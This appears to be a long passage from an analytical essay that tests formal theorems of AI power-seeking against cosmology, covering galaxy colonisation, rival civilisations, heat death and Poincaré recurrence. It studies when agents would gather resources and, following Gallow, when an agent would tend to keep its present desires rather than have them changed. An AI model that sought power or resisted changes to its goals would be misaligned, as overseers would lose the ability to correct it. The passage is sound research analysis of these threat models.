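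The match is also only statistical. Ord notes that cosmologists often treat matter as evenly spread above about 300 million light years. Even at that scale, the amount of matter in a sphere typically varies by nearly as much as its average. A craft slower than about 2% of the speed of light can never travel that far, so what it can reach depends on which galaxies happen to be nearby. For an agent in the Milky Way, the direction of the Virgo cluster, with its thousand or so galaxies, isn't interchangeable with the direction of an empty region.

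### Colonies that cannot confer

The stay-or-launch model treats an agent that has settled two galaxies as a single decision-maker. In an MDP, a policy maps the complete state of the world to an action, so the agent would have to know what is happening in both galaxies and act in both. Cosmic expansion limits this kind of coordination more than it limits travel.

According to Ord, a craft that is to return, or even send a message home, can travel only about 8.2 billion light years, half the distance to the horizon. That region holds about 2 billion galaxies, a tenth of those within reach. Ships can go farther, but their senders will never learn what became of them. Even within the smaller region, contact is temporary. Neighbouring groups of galaxies can exchange messages hundreds of times, but after about 150 billion years each group is isolated.

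In a world without surprises, isolation wouldn't reduce the number of available outcomes. The agent could load the probe with instructions for any of the ten distant fates before launch, so all 90 outcomes would remain available. Isolation does limit the agent when the right choice in one galaxy depends on news from the other. Suppose a goal is achieved only if both galaxies end up with the same use, either gardens or archives. After the probe has passed the point of no return, an accident at random rules out one of these uses in the home galaxy. An agent that could see and act everywhere would always make the galaxies match, but a colony that receives no news from home has to guess, and is right half the time.

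Over billions of years the colony may also stop pursuing the original goal. Ord counts this among the main risks for a civilisation on such a scale, and says we might prefer to call the result a new civilisation. An extreme version of this drift would make the distant fate in the model a random draw from the ten possible fates. Launching would then let the agent choose among nine lotteries instead of 90 outcomes. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of the nine lotteries is worth about 0.64 on average, while the best of the ten outcomes of staying is worth about 0.91. Launching is better in fewer than 2% of cases, compared with 90% when the agent controls the colony.

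That result doesn't hold in every orbit. Among the 100 goals that assign 1 to a single outcome and 0 to all others, launching is still better for 90, because it gives a one-in-ten chance of that outcome and not launching gives none. So, as with the button that tossed a coin, neither choice has a majority in every orbit.

The drift may be smaller than this. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if probes were aimed directly at distant galaxies, only about two steps would separate the original culture from its farthest colony, which leaves little room for evolution and makes central control easier. They were replying to Hanson, who argued that a species that spreads in short hops will tend to evolve towards fast expansion that leaves no resources for later. They also suggest that a single decision-maker could permanently set the probes' programming. That would require engineering a programme to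 keep its purpose for billions of years, and nobody has tested one for even a century.

A civilisation that can launch spacecraft may also lose control of a breakaway group. If the group leaves fast enough, it can escape forever, because by the time anyone works out which way it went, the horizon prevents any pursuer from catching it. Armstrong and Sandberg think a ruling group might therefore settle the universe first, with unobtrusive "police probes", even if it had no other use for the space.

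### Rivals

The model so far assumes that the distant galaxy stays untouched unless the agent acts. If other civilisations are also expanding, staying at home no longer preserves the ten outcomes, and launching may not add 90.

Suppose a rival will take over the agent's home galaxy unless the agent launches first and sets up a defence. Staying then leads to a single outcome, which the rival chooses, and launching is better in 90 of 91 permutations. Even if the agent's goal concerns only its home galaxy, launching is better in nine tenths of cases, because the agent keeps nine uses of that galaxy instead of losing them all. If the rival instead already holds the distant galaxy and would respond to any probe by seizing the agent's home, launching leads to a single outcome and staying is better in 10 of 11 permutations. Both majorities depend on what the rival would do, which isn't a symmetry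 of space or physical law.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that rivalry favours launching probes. Each civilisation might be content to leave the universe empty, but none can be sure that the others will, and claiming it first takes few resources. They conclude that there is no good reason to hold back. The argument is reasonable for an agent confident that it would win, or at least that its probes wouldn't provoke anyone, but it is weaker for a latecomer. They note that early civilisations can take a much larger share, and that hundreds of millions of galaxies are close enough that probes launched from them five billion years ago at 99% of light speed could have reached us by now.

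An agent can't easily tell which situation it is in, because it sees distant galaxies as they were long ago. Ord calculates that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would already have come halfway to us by the time we could first detect it. At higher speeds the warning would be shorter. A civilisation that wanted to stay hidden could delay visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer get ahead of the frontier. The theorems would therefore count "launch only if the distant galaxy is free" as an option, even though a real agent couldn't reliably carry it out.

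An MDP can include a rival only as part of the environment, with fixed probabilities for how it responds. That description doesn't fit well when the agent and the rival are each trying to predict the other. One could model them as players in a game, but then the outcomes each can bring about depend on the other's strategy, and permuting the agent's rewards might change how the rival behaves.

Rivals would also matter if dark energy fades and the horizon disappears. Ord points out that in a large enough universe with no limit on travel, a civilisation would eventually meet others on every side, however rarely they arise. Each might then still have a finite territory, with borders that depend on when its neighbours set out and how fast they travelled.

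## The universe's final state and the agent that never discounts

Theorem 6.13 is about agents that judge outcomes by their average reward over an infinite future. If a civilisation flourishes for a trillion years, then dies out and leaves the same emptiness it would have left by dying today, the trillion years add nothing to that average, because they are a zero share of infinite time. Whether the theorem has any consequences for stars, fuel or galaxies therefore depends on what the universe does after they are all gone, and physicists disagree about that. The work on the theorems doesn't discuss it, so the conclusions that follow are deductions from the definitions.

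### Heat death

The traditional prediction for the universe's final state is heat death, an equilibrium in which no free energy remains. If dark energy stays constant, expansion will make distant galaxies undetectable long before then. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, calculate that in about 150 billion years, light from everything outside our local supercluster will arrive with its wavelength stretched more than 5,000-fold. After a little over two trillion years, the factor will exceed 10⁵³, and even a gamma ray's wavelength will be longer than the distance across the horizon.

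The empty space is slightly warm. Gibbons and Hawking showed in the 1970s that a cosmic event horizon has a temperature and an entropy, as a black hole's horizon does. For a horizon at distance $R$, with area $A = 4\pi R^2$,

$$T = \frac{\hbar c}{2\pi k_B R}, \qquad S = \frac{k_B c^3 A}{4G\hbar}$$

The aestivation argument relied on this temperature as a floor. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) puts the entropy of our horizon at 2.99 × 10¹²² in units of $k_B$. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) had put it at 2.6 × 10¹²², compared with about 10¹⁰³ for everything inside the horizon. Both horizon figures assume dark energy stays constant.

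According to the cosmic no-hair theorem, every region the size of the horizon tends towards the same vacuum state, whatever it once contained. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, use it to argue that such a region eventually stops fluctuating. Different histories can lead to the same final state in the region even under reversible laws, because their traces can leave across the horizon.

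If the universe reaches the same final state whatever the agent does, all policies have the same recurrent state distribution. An agent that maximises average reward is then indifferent to whether it launches, saves resources or survives. All policies tie for every reward function in every orbit, and every state has the same POWER at $\gamma = 1$.

Turner and colleagues also define optimality at $\gamma = 1$ in another way, as the limit of what increasingly patient agents would do. An agent of that kind breaks the tie by looking at what happens before the end. Suppose it can enter the final state E at once, or first spend one step in X or in Y. Going through X changes its discounted total by

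$$\gamma\,[R(X) - R(E)]$$

The sign doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so the agent's patience doesn't affect which route it prefers. If the three rewards differ, some detour is better in two thirds of the permutations, and the direct route to heat death is better in the remaining third. Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover this case, because the one-step delay keeps the copy from being exact, as it did in the candy game. But swapping the rewards of E and X still turns every goal that favours the direct route into one that favours a detour.

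### Iron dust

The agent would have a choice if objects could last forever. In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out what cold matter does if nobody disturbs it, assuming that protons never decay and that the universe expands forever without accelerating.

Even at absolute zero, atoms occasionally tunnel past one another, so after about 10⁶⁵ years every rock has flowed into a sphere, like a drop of liquid. After about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years, nuclear reactions have turned every element into iron. A lump of iron can then tunnel into a black hole and evaporate, provided it is heavier than the smallest possible black hole. Nobody knows that minimum mass. Depending on its value, the largest objects that last forever could be planets, hills, or dust grains about a tenth of a millimetre across, or only radiation could remain. Dyson thought dust grains were the most likely. In that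 case, anything much larger would disappear within about $10^{10^{26}}$ years.

An agent that wanted to leave a permanent mark therefore couldn't use a statue or a gold plaque, but it could still decide how much dust there is and where the dust goes.

Suppose a planet-sized parcel of iron ends as radiation unless somebody grinds it into dust, and the description of the world records only which parcels became dust. An agent with ten parcels can choose among 1,024 endings. If it uses one parcel as fuel to fetch two more, it can choose among 2,048. Because 512 endings are available either way, there are 2,560 distinct endings. If each has a different reward, fetching is strictly better in 60% of the permutations of rewards among endings, staying is strictly better in 20%, and the two tie in the rest. Theorem 6.13 applies even if the journey takes a trillion years or the agent dies the day after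 it finishes grinding.

This is the strongest support that the average-reward theorem gives to gathering matter, but it comes from peculiar goals about how iron dust is arranged. A goal about living people gives the same reward in all 2,560 endings, so it adds nothing to the majority.

If dark energy stays constant, even dust that is otherwise stable won't last forever, because heat from the cosmological horizon should slowly break it up. Removing one atom from a solid takes about one electronvolt, which is about 4 × 10³³ times $k_B T$ at the horizon's temperature. By the usual Boltzmann estimate, the heat should still knock an atom loose about once in $10^{10^{33}}$ years. In that case, the conclusion is again indifference. If protons decay, the dust would disappear far sooner.

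### Living for ever on a finite store

Dyson argued that life could go on forever with a finite supply of energy by cooling down, slowing down and hibernating for longer and longer periods.

His main assumption is that a creature's experience depends on its structure and not on what it is made of. A copy that runs at half the temperature would then live the same life at half the speed. If $\theta$ is the creature's temperature and $g$ the fraction of the time it is awake, its subjective time $u$ and total energy use $E$ are

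$$u = f\int g\,\theta\, dt, \qquad E = k_B f Q \int g\,\theta^2\, dt$$

$Q$ is the entropy the creature produces in one moment of consciousness, a measure of its complexity, and $f$ is a constant that makes a moment at body temperature last about a second.

The creature has to sleep because of its waste heat. While awake, it produces heat in proportion to $\theta^2$ but can radiate at most in proportion to $\theta^3$, so below some temperature it can't stay awake continuously without warming up. Dyson therefore let both $g$ and $\theta$ fall as $t^{-\alpha}$, which makes the first integrand fall as $t^{-2\alpha}$ and the second as $t^{-3\alpha}$. For any $\alpha$ between 1/3 and 1/2, the first integral is infinite and the second is finite. With $\alpha = 3/8$, he estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight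 hours.

Krauss and Starkman replied that constant dark energy rules this out, because nothing can usefully run colder than the horizon. Each moment then uses at least $k_B Q T$ of energy. Dyson's figure for humanity is $Q = 10^{33}$, which makes the minimum about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would power at most about 5 × 10⁶⁶ moments, each lasting some 4 × 10²⁴ years, which is an enormous but finite life. These figures come from putting the floor temperature into Dyson's formulas. Dyson later accepted that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013).

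Krauss and Starkman think the scheme fails in any expanding universe. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock to wake it, and every alarm clock eventually breaks while nobody is awake to fix it. The creature can only ever absorb a finite number of background photons, so it eventually loses thermal contact with its surroundings. If its memory is finite, it also has to erase information, which uses energy each time. They argue that each such computation must leave the system in a lower energy state, and that a finite system has only finitely many lower states available. Dyson replied that the argument holds for digital machines but that analog ones could escape it.

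His 1979 lectures already described an analog memory. The angle between two stars can store a number, and as the universe expands, the number of digits one could in principle read from it grows with the logarithm of time. Neither side has designed a working creature. The point about alarm clocks seems hard to answer with any kind of memory.

The argument about memory matters more for the theorems than the argument about survival. If memory is finite, an immortal civilisation has finitely many states and must eventually repeat itself. It would then be another remnant that an agent could choose to leave behind, and a more attractive one than dust. If memory keeps growing, the number of states is infinite.

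### A universe that starts again

A gas released from one corner of a sealed box fills the box, but after a long enough time the molecules all return to the corner. This is called a Poincaré recurrence, and for a system with entropy $S$ (in units of $k_B$) it takes a time of order $e^S$.

L. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind, in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, treat everything inside our horizon as such a box. They assume that dark energy is a true constant, that ordinary quantum mechanics describes the region inside the horizon as a closed system, and that the region's entropy can't exceed the horizon's. The region's energy levels are then discrete, so a quantum version of the recurrence theorem applies. If the entropy is rounded to 10¹²⁰, a new period of cosmic inflation should begin by chance about once every $e^{10^{120}}$ years. They ignore the choice of units because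 years and seconds give practically the same number at this size.

In such a universe, an agent never loses anything permanently. A probe that crashes will eventually exist again, in front of the same planet, with the same choice. The agent can reach every long-run pattern from every state, so POWER at $\gamma = 1$ is the same in every state, and dying doesn't reduce it.

Actions can still differ in value. A policy is a fixed rule, so an agent that crashes once crashes at every recurrence, and this affects the share of time it spends in each state over the long run. In a simple version, the agent spends one step with candy, chocolate or a hug, then sits through $N$ steps of heat death and returns to the start. Candy is still best in only a third of the permutations, as in the original game, so the theorem's majority survives. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best choice can beat the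 worst by at most $1/(N+2)$ in average reward per step. When $N$ is a recurrence time, that difference is a decimal point followed by roughly 10¹²⁰ zeros, which is too small for any physical agent to detect.

L. Dyson and colleagues themselves found the picture hard to believe. Among all the recurrences that would permit life, only a tiny minority start with a proper Big Bang, so our orderly universe would be a rare exception. Far more would look like our world but with some inexplicable feature, such as background radiation at 10 degrees above absolute zero with the chemical elements unchanged. They concluded that dark energy may not be a true constant.

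*Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology* accepts that recurrences happen but argues that they create no paradox, because the equations that govern them are different from those that govern cosmic history. *Quantum Exclusion of Positive Cosmological Constant?* (2014) argues that a universe dominated by constant dark energy breaks down long before a recurrence would occur. *Gravity can significantly modify classical and quantum Poincare recurrence theorems* (2016) finds that black holes can lengthen or shorten the time until a recurrence.

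Boddy and colleagues accept that the region inside the horizon recurs if it is a closed system with a finite number of independent quantum states. If it is part of a larger system with infinitely many, they argue, it settles into a state that doesn't change at all. A thermometer in that state would register the horizon's warmth, but no thermometers are left, and without one nothing happens. The theorems then give the same result as for heat death, where POWER is equal because everything is lost. Under recurrence, POWER is equal because nothing is ever lost. Which explanation is right depends on an unsolved problem in quantum gravity that no experiment seems likely to settle soon.

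### No last state

The number of states could well be infinite. *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015) points out that if today's dark energy can decay into a vacuum with no energy, the number of independent quantum states and the recurrence time are both infinite. Dark energy that fades away could have a similar effect, and so would a memory that never fills up.

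The theorems assume a finite model. An infinite model raises a more basic problem than how to compare infinite orbits. If an agent never sees the same state twice, the long-run share of time it spends in each state is zero. These shares don't add up to 1, so they can't represent the agent's options.

The long-run average reward can also be undefined. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight and so on, its running average never settles and keeps swinging between about ⅔ and ⅓. There may also be no best policy. If an agent can stop after $n$ steps for a permanent reward of $1 - 1/n$, it always does better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it never stops. A modeller can avoid these problems by grouping the states into finitely many kinds, such as "somebody is alive" and "nobody is". The result then depends on the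 grouping, as it did for the robot in the street.

### How patient an agent would have to be

An agent with discount rate $\gamma$ looks ahead about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If each step is a year, looking ahead 10 billion years requires $1-\gamma$ to be about 10⁻¹⁰, so $\gamma$ is about 0.9999999999.

| Discount per year | Looks ahead about | Weight of a reward 10 billion years away |
|---|---|---|
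| 1% | 100 years | 10^(−44 million) |
| one part in a million | 1 million years | 10^(−4,343) |
| one part in a billion | 1 billion years | 0.00005 |
| one part in 10 billion | 10 billion years | 0.37 |
| one part in 100 billion | 100 billion years | 0.90 |

If the model has one step a second, the same 10 billion years needs $1-\gamma$ to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Because POWER is continuous in $\gamma$, a strict gain at $\gamma = 1$ also holds for agents that are patient enough. In the case of the dust, an agent has to care about what happens after $10^{10^{26}}$ years, when only dust is left, so $1-\gamma$ can't be much larger than $10^{-10^{26}}$. An agent that looks ahead 10 billion years is not nearly patient enough.

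In the heat-death case there is no strict gain at $\gamma = 1$ to carry over. Continuity then has the opposite effect, and makes differences in POWER vanish as patience grows. Suppose a surviving agent can hold either of two states for $T$ years, while a destroyed one leaves a single wreck for the same time, and the same final state follows in both cases. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, survival is ahead by

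$$\Delta\text{POWER} = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{6}$$

If $T$ is 10³⁷ years, a possible lifetime for the proton, an agent that discounts by one part in 10 billion a year gets the full advantage of 1/6. An agent that discounts by one part in 10⁴⁰ a year gets a thousandth of that, and one that never discounts gets none.

Recurrence gives a similar result. Turner and colleagues show that POWER can differ by at most $1-\gamma$ across a reversible step. If the return trip takes up to $T$ steps, this bound becomes $1-\gamma^T$. When $T$ is a recurrence time, the bound is practically 1 for any discount a human could describe, so it places no real limit on how much POWER an agent can lose by dying.

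So Theorem 6.13 fits a moderately patient agent better than a perfectly patient one. Take the agent that looks ahead 10 billion years, and suppose it chooses among galaxies that it can reach and put to use within 100 million years and that then stay as they are for at least a trillion. About 1% of its discounted time comes before it arrives, and practically none comes after the galaxies change. It can treat them as permanent. If the uses on one side contain a copy of those on the other, every goal that favours the smaller side by more than 0.04 per step has its own partner that favours the larger side. (The margin is four times the 1%, because the approximation can be off by that much for each side, before and after the swap.)

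The approximation holds only if the agent's effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is much longer than the time it takes to reach a place and much shorter than the time the place will last. An agent that discounted by one part in 10¹⁵ a year would be too patient for the approximation to hold, because the smallest stars burn out after about 10 trillion years and 99% of the agent's discount weight falls after that.

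## Results that compare resources instead of copied options

In the stay-or-launch model, an agent that cares only about its home galaxy gains nothing from a distant one, because it can't bring anything back. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) instead assumes that the agent can take resources from a place it doesn't care about and spend them in a place it does. The paper holds the agent's goal fixed, so its proof doesn't need permuted rewards or relabelled copies. The proof relies on facts about what it takes to obtain resources and what they can do, which are easier to check against physics.

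### A universe of regions

The universe in this model has finitely many regions, each with finitely many possible states. At every step the agent takes one action in each region, and a region's next state depends only on its present state and that action. The agent also holds a pool of resources. It assigns part of the pool to each region, and this determines which actions it can take there. Those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. If $R^t$ is the pool at step $t$, $R_i^t$ the part assigned to region $i$, and $N_i^t$ whatever region $i$ gives back, the next pool is

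$$R^{t+1} = \Big(R^t \setminus \bigcup_i R_i^t\Big) \cup \bigcup_i N_i^t$$

A resource can be anything that makes actions available, including a technology. The agent stops after finitely many steps, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states:

$$U(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

Four definitions lead up to the theorem:

- The agent is *indifferent* to region $i$ if $U_i$ has the same value for every state of that region.
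- A *null action* yields no resource beyond those the agent put in.
- A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that gives back, at every step, everything the agent put in, and at some step gives back something more. A *free lunch* needs nothing put in.
- A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves spare.

Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region $i$. Suppose some plan for the other regions yields more than $u$, and a compatible cheap lunch in region $i$ supplies what this plan needs at each step. By Theorem 2, if the agent is indifferent to region $i$, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. A strategy that takes nothing from region $i$ gets at most $u$ from the other regions, and because the agent is indifferent to region $i$, nothing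 that happens there can make up the difference.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about region $i$. If the region's best and worst states differ in value by $\Delta u_i$, the same conclusion holds as long as the better plan is worth more than $u + \Delta u_i$.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the mathematics isn't difficult and that readers who already find the conclusion obvious will think the theorems trivial. The model is still useful because it shows which assumptions the obvious argument needs.

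### The Bit Universe

The worked example is a universe whose regions are strings of symbols. Each symbol is a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one 0 or 1 in each region, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and gives each region a weight.

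For example, suppose the home region is 0000 and the agent is indifferent to a neighbouring region, 0101. Using only its home region, the agent can burn two of the 0s to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all four symbols in the neighbouring region, it can turn all four 0s at home into 1s. By Theorem 3, an agent that cared about the neighbouring region would still burn something there if that region's best and worst states differed by less than two units of value.

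Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this more generally. If the agent is indifferent to exactly one region, and the other regions together contain at least as many 0s as that region has symbols, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the region's symbols. An agent that gives the region a positive weight still leaves at most one 0 there, and burns the other 0s or turns them into 1s.

One objection to such conclusions is that the universe has plenty of resources, so an agent could leave any particular place alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute a version of this to Tipler, who argued that powerful agents would ignore humanity for that reason. They reply that the agent would take resources from every region where extraction yields more than it uses, even if there is more energy elsewhere.

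That reply is right when more resources always help with a goal, but abundance matters when the goal can be completed. Suppose the example had a third region of four symbols, and the agent were indifferent to it as well. Burning either outside region would then be enough to finish the home string, so some optimal strategies would leave the neighbouring region untouched, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Similarly, an agent that wanted only one garden in its home galaxy might have no use for matter from most other galaxies.

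### What the theorem assumes about distance

The theorem requires resources that yield more than extracting them uses. To support the claim that such resources exist, Benson-Tilsen and Soares give figures for Earth, where a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules in living matter. The surplus could be much larger in space, if Armstrong and Sandberg are right that launching probes at every reachable galaxy would take only hours of the energy collected by a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

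Regions in the model affect one another only through the shared pool. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this isn't entirely realistic, since real physics has no built-in boundaries. The assumption is more accurate for regions that are far apart, because two galaxies a billion light years apart can't influence each other for at least a billion years.

Resources in the shared pool have no location, so energy from one region is available in any other at the next step, however far apart they are. A modeller could fix this by treating "fuel in Andromeda" and "fuel at home" as different resources, with a series of actions that turns one into the other. But fuel burnt on the journey doesn't come back at the next step, so the trip doesn't meet the definition of a cheap lunch. The solar panels that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give as an example don't meet it either, because they take time to return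 the resources spent on them. The proof uses the cheap lunch only to show that the agent can carry out the whole plan, so the conclusion still follows if one can show that directly.

So the trip is worthwhile only if the agent ends with more 1s than it would by staying at home. In the example with four symbols, suppose that reaching the neighbouring region takes two units of energy. The agent has to burn two of its home symbols to supply the energy, which leaves two to turn into 1s, the same number it would have ended with at home. If the trip takes one unit, the agent ends with three 1s and should go.

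These rough estimates of the energy needed to move fuel are not from the paper. Accelerating hydrogen to 12% of the speed of light takes about as much energy as fusing it would release, so sending fuel faster than this uses more energy than the fuel delivers, unless the receiver can recover some of its kinetic energy. At 1% of light speed, accelerating the fuel takes less than a hundredth of the energy that fusing it would release. An agent willing to wait hundreds of millions of years can therefore gain energy by moving fuel between nearby galaxies.

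Sending energy as light is faster. A beam of infrared light from a transmitter a million kilometres wide would spread to only about 20 million kilometres after a billion light years, which is huge but not absurd for a civilisation that can take planets apart. Expansion also stretches the light and weakens it. Suppose a probe travels at almost the speed of light to a galaxy that is a fraction $x$ of the way to the event horizon, and immediately begins beaming energy home. If space expands exponentially, the share of the energy that survives the stretching is

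$$\frac{1-2x}{1-x}$$

This is 94% for a galaxy now 1 billion light years away, 68% at 4 billion and 6% at 8 billion. It falls to zero at Ord's limit for return messages, and nine tenths of the reachable galaxies lie beyond that limit. For an agent whose goal concerns only its home galaxy, the theorem therefore gives no reason to take those galaxies. The agent would need another motive, such as keeping a rival out.

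The model also leaves out impatience, because it counts only the final state. An agent that discounts by 1% a year would give energy from the nearest star 63% of full weight if a probe travelled there at a tenth of light speed and sent the energy back as light. Energy from the Andromeda galaxy would take at least 5 million years to obtain, so it would count for almost nothing, as rewards from the Virgo cluster did. At the other extreme, if the final state is a heat death that nothing can alter, no plan is worth more than $u$ and the theorem yields no conclusion.

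*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* objects that theorems of this kind depend on substantial assumptions about the environment, such as the rules for regions and resources. The assumptions about resources are substantial, though an agent can check them place by place. The paper also objects that such theorems assume discounted sums of reward, but that objection doesn't apply to this model, which values only the final state. Thorstad separately objects that the result is really a premise about how an agent trades off values. That seems fair of Theorem 3, whose conclusion depends on how little the agent cares about the region it would strip.

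### Tarsney's grades of convergence

Tarsney tries to assume less about the world. He uses finite decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events happen, and every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. The agent's power at any point in the tree is the set of lotteries it can still bring about.

He then imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and has a randomly generated goal. The probability distribution over goals must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any range of utilities, and must give probability 0 to goals that value all outcomes equally. It can otherwise have any shape. A relation between sets of lotteries is *weakly convergent* if such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked set as the lower. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent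 is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked set, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses the higher-ranked set with probability 1.

| How the larger set of lotteries relates to the smaller | Strongest grade proved |
|---|---|
| it contains the smaller set and something more | strict |
| it contains the smaller set in its interior | absolute |
| it contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set and something more | weak |
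| it contains a relabelled copy in its interior | strict |

A lottery is in the interior of a set if the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other and still have a lottery in the set. The first two rows don't use the copy condition, but the last two use it again, now applied to final outcomes.

Even if one action offers a copy of another's options plus an extra one, a strict majority of agents may not prefer it. In Tarsney's counterexample, one action gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between a relabelled copy of those probabilities (1/3, 1/2 and 1/6) and an extra option (1/6, 2/3 and 1/6). The agent takes the first action if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A, so an agent with random preferences is equally likely to take either.

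If every lottery an agent can bring about now were in the interior of the set it could bring about with more matter, that would be very strong support for gathering matter. Suppose a goal concerns three possible uses of the home galaxy, and the agent's present resources let it bring about any one of them with 80% probability, with the rest split evenly between the other two. More matter, and the better planning and defences it allows, would raise the 80% to 95%. All the old lotteries would then be in the interior of the new set, so every goal that isn't indifferent among the three uses would favour getting the matter. This argument doesn't require relabelling or counting a majority of goals.

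Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is bound to be useful, just as free birthday candles would be. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but not empty, because they imply that an agent may accept a loss or a risk to gain power. In the example with three uses, an agent that gives them utilities of 1, ½ and 0 would accept up to an 11.7% chance of a failure that guarantees the worst use, if success raised its control from 80% to 95%.

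Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely meet the conditions in the first two rows, because nearly every action closes off something. His survival example assumes that a living agent could produce the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. That assumption fails when the world is described in detail, because an idle probe differs from a cloud of fragments, and the argument then has to rely on relabelled copies.

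The same problem arises with distant galaxies. If outcomes include the condition of a distant galaxy, an agent that has used the galaxy's matter can no longer leave it untouched, so the larger set of outcomes doesn't contain the smaller one. It does so only if outcomes leave out whatever the agent used up. In the stay-or-launch model, the large majority for launching came from goals that distinguish the distant galaxy's possible fates, whereas Tarsney's strongest result requires goals that ignore them.

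### Options that no one can rank without knowing the goal

Tarsney's proof that power can't rank every pair of options uses a choice between two actions. With ten outcomes, the first action lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each.

An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible should rule out the terrible one, for an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 for the other action. An agent that wants only one of the ten should raise that outcome's probability, for an expected utility of 1/4, compared with 1/9. Most agents will take the first action if most are easy to please, and the second if most are hard to please. Tarsney's conditions on random goals allow either population, so no theorem that assumes only those conditions can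 establish which action is more likely.

An agent deciding what to do with its energy could face a similar choice. It might build defences at home if it mainly fears one disaster, or gather as much matter as possible if it mainly wants something rare, and each option gives it power that the other doesn't.

The ranking problem disappears at the top of the scale. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so nothing can have a higher expected utility, whatever an agent wants. Expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and requires agents to give up other things they may want, such as a quiet life.

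Colonies too far apart to exchange messages can't respond to one another's accidents, so near-certain control over everything within reach is probably impossible. Near-certain control over a home galaxy is conceivable, but an agent that already has it has little reason to want more. With the utilities of 1, ½ and 0, raising control from 99.99% to 99.999% is worth less than a 0.007% risk of the worst use. Power is most attractive to an agent that could go from having little of it to almost all of it. An agent whose goals concern only its home galaxy would have much less reason to seek power well before it had settled a billion galaxies.

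### Gallow's random desires

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. A desire function assigns a number to every "world", a complete way things could turn out. Under his probability distribution over desires, every world's value has the same average and is distributed symmetrically around it. The values of different worlds are independent, so knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes any other. He also assumes that no world can result from two different actions, because a complete world includes the action itself. Ofer's atomic tree has the same property.

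From this he proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, however different their consequences. With three or more actions, their chances of being the best can differ. If the desires follow identical normal distributions, an action is more likely to be the best if it leaves less to chance. The relevant quantity is

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if Sia takes action $A$. This equals 1 if the result is certain, and falls as the probability spreads over more worlds. An average of many independent values tends to be close to the mean, so an action with scattered results seldom looks outstanding.

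Launching a probe may have many possible outcomes. Suppose the launch has ten equally likely outcomes, while each of two ways of staying at home has one certain outcome. The magnitude $\lVert P_A \rVert$ for the launch is then about 0.32, and Sia launches with a probability of about 26%, compared with 33% if the three actions were equally likely. Gallow doesn't discuss this case, but the figure follows from his assumptions. He does prove that any one of $n$ actions has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being the best, which is 25% for three actions. Sia is therefore biased against long, unpredictable journeys, but only slightly.

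Gallow does find a bias towards keeping options open. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and taking a prize ends the game, she will probably wait. With 100 prizes and identical distributions, she waits on the first day 99% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the candy game. He also finds a bias towards keeping her present desires. If changed desires would commit her to prize *a*, while her present ones would let her choose between *a* and *b*, she keeps her present desires in two thirds of cases.

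The bias towards later choices is strong in games like these, but it is weak evidence about survival or resources. Gallow's Russian roulette example shows that an agent can tend to keep choices open without tending to stay alive. Sia can safely end the game or play a round, which has a 1/6 chance of killing her and gives her another choice if she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. Even with a limit of two rounds, she plays the first about 64% of the time if every possible ending counts as a separate world. Gallow adds that an action can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. People asked to name a number up to a billion favour round numbers, but hardly anyone will name 500,000,000.

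### Two objections to random desires

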